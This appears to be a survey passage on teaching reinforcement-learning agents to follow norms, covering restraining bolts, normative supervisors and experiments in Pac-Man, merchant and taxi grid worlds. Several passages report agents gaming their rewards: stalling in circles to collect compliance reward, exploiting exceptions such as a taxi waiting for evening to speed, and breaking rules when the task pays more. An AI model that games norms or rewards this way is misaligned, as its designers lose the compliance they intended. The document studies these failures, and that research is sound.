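Sometimes an expert can perform a task but nobody has written down its rules. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, record the expert's behaviour through the bolt's sensors, infer an automaton from these recordings and use it as the bolt of a different agent. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* describes the three pairs of agents in detail:

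| Game | Expert | Learner | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | fires at bricks, knows only the paddle's position | bounces a ball, knows its position and speed | clear the columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | moves in four directions | turns and drives | visit red, green and blue in order |
| Minecraft-like world | jumps straight to any resource or tool | turns and drives | get iron, get wood, use the factory |

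In Sapientino, for instance, "red, green, blue" is a good trace, while "blue" and "red, green, green" are bad ones. The L* algorithm learns the automaton, normally with help from a teacher who knows the right answer. The teacher judges whether particular traces are acceptable and gives a counterexample when a proposed automaton is wrong. Here a program replaces the teacher and answers from the recordings. It rejects a trace only if that trace was recorded as bad, and approves an automaton once the automaton classifies every recorded trace correctly.

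As a result, the method can accept mistakes that the expert never made. Suppose the recordings for the Minecraft-like task contain one good trace, "iron, wood, factory", and three bad ones: the empty trace, "wood" and "iron, wood, toolshed". L* queries every one-event trace, including "grass". Since "grass" is not among the bad traces, the program accepts it, and the learner would later be rewarded just for collecting grass. The recordings therefore need to include enough failures as well as successes.

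In all three games, the inferred automaton was consistent with the task and the learner completed the task. Only the automaton and the sensors carried over to the learner, which had different actions and a different description of the world from the expert's and had to learn its own policy. De Giacomo and colleagues do not report learning curves or a comparison with another method. One success per game shows that the method can work, but not how often it would. The expert was also easier to learn from than a person would be, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves and used it both to label the expert's traces and to check the learner's policy.

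### When the task pays more than the rule

A bolt only adds rewards, so the optimal policy will break the bolt's rule whenever doing so earns more in total. Suppose a robot gets 10 for delivering a parcel, and a bolt adds 5 at the end of the episode if the robot has stayed out of a meeting room. If the only route to the recipient goes through that room, the robot gets 5 for following the rule and 10 for breaking it, ignoring discounting. The optimal policy is therefore to break it, and more training would make the robot more likely to do so. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees the highest total reward, not compliance.

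The robot may break the rule even when it could get both rewards. Suppose the route through the room takes 4 steps and a detour takes 12, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and both rewards are given on delivery. The short route is worth 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3 and the detour (10 + 5) × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 4.7. The bolt's reward would have to be more than about 13.2 for the detour to be worth more.

This limits how well a bolt transfers. A rule reward of 15 would be enough in this building, but in another building where the detour takes 20 steps, it would be worth only 25 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 3.4, and the robot would go through the room again. The automaton would still be correct, but someone would have to adjust its reward. De Giacomo and colleagues say the bolt's designer needs to know the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards, but they leave open how to choose the right scale. They do not guarantee compliance during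 or after training.

### Penalties for breaking norms

Rewarding compliance also causes a problem with conditional rules. An agent complies with "do not cut trees" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect the reward by wasting time. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) observed agents going in circles for this reason.

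They give an example in which no reward works. A merchant gets 50 for each piece of wood or ore it collects and 100 for each one it sells. It starts in an area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out or make futile attempts to escape, and after 15 attempts the episode ends with a penalty of 50. The bolt pays r for every step on which the merchant obeys a ban on cutting wood. With γ = 0.9, there are two requirements:

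- Cutting a tree brings 50 at once and 100 six steps later, and costs one payment of r. To prevent it, r must exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1.
- Stalling for 15 steps brings in five more payments than going to market. To prevent it, r must be below about 60.0.

This calculation assumes that the rewards resume after the merchant cuts a tree. In the original construction, a broken "always" rule stays broken for the rest of the episode, so cutting forfeits more reward and any r above 22.0 prevents it. But any r above 21.6 also makes it worthwhile for the merchant to stall for one step before fighting, so there is still no suitable value of r.

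Neufeld and colleagues therefore use a *normative restraining bolt*, which reverses the original design by penalizing violations. Each of its automata detects a violation, such as "eventually (at a tree and cutting)", and the agent receives a penalty when it occurs, so it gains nothing by stalling. The automaton then resets, because otherwise the agent could repeat the violation without further penalty.

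Separate penalties can also express norms that are hard to combine in one formula. One example is a "contrary-to-duty" obligation, which applies only after the agent has broken another norm. Neufeld and colleagues tested three sets of norms on a larger merchant map, with 5,000 training episodes for each:

| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over all goods | 5 and 120 | handed over its goods in an area it had to cross, and went around one it could avoid |
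| do not cut wood, except when carrying none | 100, cancelled by a reward of 100 if the exception applies | cut one tree |
| reach the market before sunset | 50 | took a shorter, less profitable route |

An agent can sometimes exploit an exception to a norm. If dropping its wood carried no penalty, the merchant could drop it to qualify for the exception again. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls the gaming of norms "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer did not intend.

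### Computing penalties from a ranking

The 2024 penalties came from trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, instead compute penalties from a ranking of the norms. In their *ordered* bolts, each norm is a separate objective with its own Q-function, which estimates the discounted number of future violations. Before training, a program finds every policy optimal for some combination of penalties. From these it selects the policy with the fewest violations of the highest-ranked norm, breaking ties by the next norm and so on, with the task last. Linear programming then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking.

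In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. With only the lower-priority norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed that area, reached the market in time and stayed out of another dangerous area, although that meant collecting fewer resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already had a reason to go to the market.

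For the norms about danger and handing over goods, the program found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the hand-tuned ones.

Separate Q-functions also allow a norm to be switched off without retraining, by setting its weight to zero. In one test, an exception to the ban on cutting wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed one tree before then, cut another afterwards and then obeyed the ban again. In general, though, the stored values describe what happens if the agent continues with its old policy. Acting on them under changed norms should be no worse than keeping that policy, but it may not be optimal. Kuric and colleagues avoided a similar problem by learning a set of policies.

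The main obstacle is computation. Finding the penalties for two norms on this small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The calculation depends on the map and the task rewards, so a merchant in a new region would need new penalties even if its norms stayed the same.

Rankings also cannot cover every situation in which breaking a norm would be justified. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) proposes a version that links norms to the human values behind them and allows violations that those values justify.

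### Larger tests in Pac-Man

A strict ranking of norms can fail when every action carries some risk. If avoiding collisions always comes first, the best policy for a self-driving car is to stay in the garage. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use this example in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* to argue for a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one. For each set of norms, their program trains neural networks with 100 different combinations of penalties and picks the combination with the best overall score.

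They tested this in a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player earns points by eating food pellets and, at certain times, ghosts. One norm forbids eating ghosts. A conflicting and more important one requires eating a ghost before the score reaches 100. Each row averages 20 trained policies over 10,000 games each:

| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Deadline missed | Games won |
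|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% |
| eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | not applicable | 93% |
| eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | not applicable | 89% |
| both norms | DQN | 0.09 in violation of the ban, as a lower priority | 41% | 18% |
| both norms | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |

With both norms, the ideal is to eat exactly one ghost per game, and PPO came close. DQN usually ate none and lost most of its games. Under the ban alone, compliance lowered DQN's average score from 1,490 to 869, because ghosts are worth many points.

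These figures are much better evidence of reliability than the merchant's routes, but they cover only one maze. When the network learned from screen images, it obeyed the ban on eating ghosts but failed to learn the conflicting norms. The bolt still received correct labels in these tests, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that detection errors would cause undeserved or missing penalties.

None of the three studies of normative bolts moved a trained agent or a tuned bolt to a new environment. In Pac-Man, each set of norms required training new networks, and each of the longer runs took about five hours. On the old merchant map, the researchers' search found different penalties from the 2025 method but led to the same policy, so the penalties can vary somewhat without changing the policy, at least on that map.

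## Normative supervisors: experiments with norms checked by a reasoner

A restraining bolt compiles each norm into an automaton before training begins, whereas a normative supervisor keeps the norms as a list of written rules and uses a reasoning program to determine at every step which actions they allow. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached such a program to agents that had already learned to play Pac-Man, so they could change the norms without retraining the agents.

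### Rules with exceptions

The rules are in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with duties, and "defeasible" means that an exception can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three main kinds of norm:

- obligations, including prohibitions, which are obligations not to do something
- permissions, which act as exceptions to prohibitions
- "counts as" rules, which connect concrete acts to the more abstract terms in other norms

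*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law. A car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if that is safe. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The permission overrides the prohibition if nothing is near the car, but it doesn't apply if turning would take the car within half a metre of a cyclist, so the prohibition stands in that case.

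The theorem prover SPINdle draws these conclusions. It proves an obligation only if the conditions of a rule supporting it hold and every opposing rule either does not apply or loses to a stronger one. The designer can specify which of two conflicting rules is stronger. The running time grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Before each of Pac-Man's moves, the supervisor does the following:

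1. It turns the game state into facts, such as the ghosts' positions and whether Pac-Man can currently eat them.
2. It gives these facts and the norms to SPINdle.
3. It removes every action that SPINdle proves to be forbidden.
4. It passes the remaining actions to the agent, which takes the one with the highest Q-value.

If no action remains, the supervisor scores each possible action by the number of norms it satisfies minus the number it breaks. The agent then chooses among the actions with the highest score.

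The main norm was "do not eat ghosts". Pac-Man can only move or stop, so "counts as" rules have to connect moves to eating. For example, if an edible ghost is within one cell of the square to the north, moving north counts as eating it. The rule is deliberately cautious because the ghost's next move is unknown.

Neufeld and colleagues used a 20-by-11 maze with two ghosts, each worth 200 points when edible. One policy, "safe", had learned to avoid ghosts at all times, and another, "hungry", had learned to hunt edible ones. Each row covers 100 games:

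| Policy | Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | none | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| hungry | none | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| safe | eat no ghosts | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| hungry | eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| hungry | eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| hungry | eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger points | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

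The hungry policy followed three different sets of norms almost perfectly without retraining. But each row covers only 100 games, so a count of zero ghosts is still consistent with a true rate of about 3 per 100 games.

The supervisor also records each violation, and these records revealed situations that the norms did not cover. Pac-Man could be trapped with no compliant move, or could reach a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. In the second case, the ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied. The researchers therefore added a norm to keep Pac-Man away from four points in the maze where this could happen. Violations fell from one ghost in 100 games to none, too small a difference to show that the extra norm helped.

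### Learning from the reasoner's verdicts

The supervisor intervenes only when a violation is one move away. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that doesn't detect that a road is private until it gets there, and then has to turn back. With the rule available earlier, the car would have planned another route.

The 2022 method therefore uses the reasoner during training. The agent learns a second Q-function, Q_N, from a reward of −1 whenever SPINdle proves the chosen action forbidden and 0 otherwise. It learns the usual Q-function for the task, Q_R, at the same time. Neufeld tested two ways of combining them:

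- *Weighted sum*: choose the action with the highest Q_R + w · Q_N, where w is a positive weight.
- *Thresholded ranking*: cap Q_N at a threshold, keep the actions with the highest capped value, and choose the one with the highest Q_R among them. Neufeld set the threshold to 0, which Q_N can never exceed, so avoiding violations always came first.

Suppose moving north has Q_N = −0.4 and Q_R = 300, while moving east has Q_N = 0 and Q_R = 120. The ranking selects east, but the weighted sum selects east only if w is greater than 450.

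Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. Doubling the penalty doubles every value of Q_N and leaves their order unchanged. But the weighted sum still requires someone to choose a large enough weight.

The first tests used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. The norm was now "be benevolent", with rules that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

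| Training | Supervisor during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| task reward and verdicts | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| task reward and verdicts | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the thresholded ranking led to the same optimal policy, so one row covers both. Combining training on the verdicts with supervision worked best. Training alone removed most violations. Supervision alone removed all of them but ruined the agent's score, because its policy had not taken the norm into account.

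The two techniques produced different results in a larger maze with two ghosts, where a linear function of features replaced the Q-tables. The agent with the weighted sum won 92 per cent of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. The agent with the thresholded ranking stayed at its starting point, where it could not break the norm. The same problem with strict rankings led Neufeld and colleagues to use a looser ranking for restraining bolts in 2026.

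### The dispute over temporal logic

Neufeld argues in the 2022 paper that LTL suits plain safety rules better than legal or ethical norms. Permissions are one difficulty. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no LTL formula can stand for "p is obligatory" and also be true exactly when the agent complies. The negation, "p is not obligatory", is a permission, which nobody can violate, so every sequence of events complies with it. A sequence that also complies with the obligation would have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

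LTL can still describe which sequences comply with a norm. A duty to do p whenever q holds becomes "always (if q, then p)". An exception for r adds a condition, giving "always (if q and not r, then p)". This works, but writing every exception into the conditions is tedious.

It is harder to express a duty that arises only after another has been broken. The merchant from the restraining-bolt experiments, for example, must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. A naive encoding is:

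always (not in danger) and always (if in danger and attacked, then negotiate)

The second part adds nothing, because it is automatically true for a merchant that is never in danger. If the only road to the market leads through a dangerous area, the whole formula becomes false when the merchant enters, whether it then negotiates or fights, so an agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula has no reason to negotiate. Without the first part, the agent would have no reason to avoid danger.

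Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni also wrote an algorithm that uses a reasoner to find every state that violates the norms and then produces an LTL formula for avoiding those states. It handles exceptions and "counts as" rules but has trouble with duties of this kind.

A reasoner alone does not solve the problem. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) trained the merchant with the 2022 method, and the merchant fought the bandits. Every action in the dangerous area already violated the first norm, so fighting and negotiating received the same penalty, and fighting let the merchant keep its goods.

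The 2024 version therefore also counts violations. Fighting breaks two norms, while negotiating breaks only one. The agent first keeps the actions with the best Q_N, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and finally chooses the one with the highest task value. With this change, the merchant handed over its goods.

However, the count only breaks ties. Q_N still loses 1 for each step with a violation, no matter how many norms the merchant breaks in that step. If negotiating kept the merchant in danger for one step longer than fighting, the merchant would go back to fighting.

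The 2024 version also corrects how the reasoner handles "counts as" rules. Suppose that unloading goods and singing both count as negotiating. The earlier supervisor had to translate the duty to negotiate into duties about particular actions, so it would have required the merchant to do both, although the merchant can take only one action at a time. The new version adds the chosen action to the facts and checks whether the merchant has negotiated, so either action is enough.

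Automata can also represent the merchant's second duty if each norm has its own automaton, as in the normative restraining bolts described earlier. Fighting then incurs two penalties and negotiating only one. The naive encoding fails because it combines the norms into a single formula that is either true or false.

Separate automata can also express deadlines, such as the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset. Neufeld acknowledges that the supervisor's logic cannot express them.

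### Weighing conflicting norms

A reasoner can settle a conflict between norms by letting the stronger one defeat the weaker one. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who has to obey the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. If the second norm is stronger, speeding is not a violation and carries no penalty. This seems right when the conflict is outside the agent's control, but if the agent caused it, a penalty might be appropriate to discourage it from getting into such situations. The 2022 method does not distinguish between the two cases.

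Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), give norms weights instead. Each norm is a temporal-logic formula, and when the agent cannot obey every norm, it minimises the weighted total of its violations. Violating the weaker norm in a conflict still adds to this total, so the agent has a reason to avoid conflicts. They tested the method in four vacuum-cleaning scenarios and report that the agent behaved reasonably in all of them, including when its actions had unlucky outcomes. But the method needs a model of the environment in advance, and Neufeld points out that it cannot represent "counts as" rules and has no natural way to express permissions.

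### Norms that several stakeholders argue about

The supervisors described so far take the norms and their exceptions from a single rule base. In a doctoral thesis presented in March 2026, Alcaraz proposes a pipeline in which several stakeholders can disagree about when a norm applies. A program represents each stakeholder by a set of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments that stand defeat all its attackers.

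In one example, the norm is that vehicles may not stop on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception for taxis, and the police argue against it if there is a parking space nearby. The exception therefore applies only when there is no parking nearby, and a taxi that stops on the road beside an almost empty car park violates the norm.

As in Neufeld's method, the agent learns a second Q-function from the verdicts and prioritises minimising violations over maximising reward. The stakeholders' arguments are needed only during training, so a manufacturer can remove them from the finished system. This keeps the arguments private and saves the computation needed to run the reasoner.

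Alcaraz tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. The agents trained for 2 million steps in the first two tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| basic task | reward of 77, where the best possible without violations was 79 |
| no cost for time spent before the pick-up | best possible reward with no violations, but the taxi waited until evening, when an exception let it drive fast |
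| the speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | the taxi obeyed the limit |
| a shortcut across the pavement | the strict agent did not take it, while an agent that tolerated one violation did and earned more |

The taxi that waited for evening is an example of the norm avoidance mentioned earlier, since it exploited an exception meant for taxis running late.

Alcaraz judged the final behaviour by watching a separate run of the trained policy and compared the method only with a variant of itself. The pipeline also includes an algorithm that extracts exceptions to norms from behavioural data. Alcaraz evaluated this algorithm separately on classification datasets, so these experiments did not test the whole pipeline from data to trained agent.

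### What carries over to a new environment

A rule such as "do not eat ghosts" applies in any maze, but the other parts of a normative agent depend more on the environment:

| Part | What a new environment requires | What the studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| rule base | no change, if the rules use general terms | the same norms on two merchant maps |
| mapping from states to facts | new code or detectors if the observations differ | no change of sensors |
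| learned violation function | retraining if the layout, dynamics or norms change | retraining, but no reuse of a trained function on a new map |

In the merchant test, Neufeld increased the number of dangerous areas from two to four and trained an agent on the new map with the same norms. The merchant entered one area that it could have avoided, because the alternative route led through two others. It also handed over its goods each time it was attacked. The norms therefore worked on both maps, although the best way to follow them differed.

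Some rules are less portable, such as the Pac-Man norm about danger points, which refers to four locations in one maze. Someone would have to find the corresponding points in another maze. The games also gave the reasoner exact facts, whereas on a robot, detection errors like those discussed earlier could cause it to forbid a harmless action or allow a violation.

For the merchant, Neufeld used the reasoner in advance to count how many norms each action would break under every combination of relevant facts. Building this table took 0.48 seconds, and using it cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. The table does not depend on the map, so it should also work on another map with the same norms, facts and actions. However, its size doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact.

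Changing the norms can cause problems for a learned violation function even when the environment stays the same. In the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost. With a supervisor, an agent trained only on the task followed the new rules and ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent that learned from the verdicts still avoided both ghosts, because its features did not distinguish their colours. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

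Alcaraz includes in the agent's state whether each norm is on, off or left to the stakeholders, so a person can switch a familiar norm on or off without retraining the agent. The agent cannot follow an entirely new norm this way, because it has never learned which actions would violate it.
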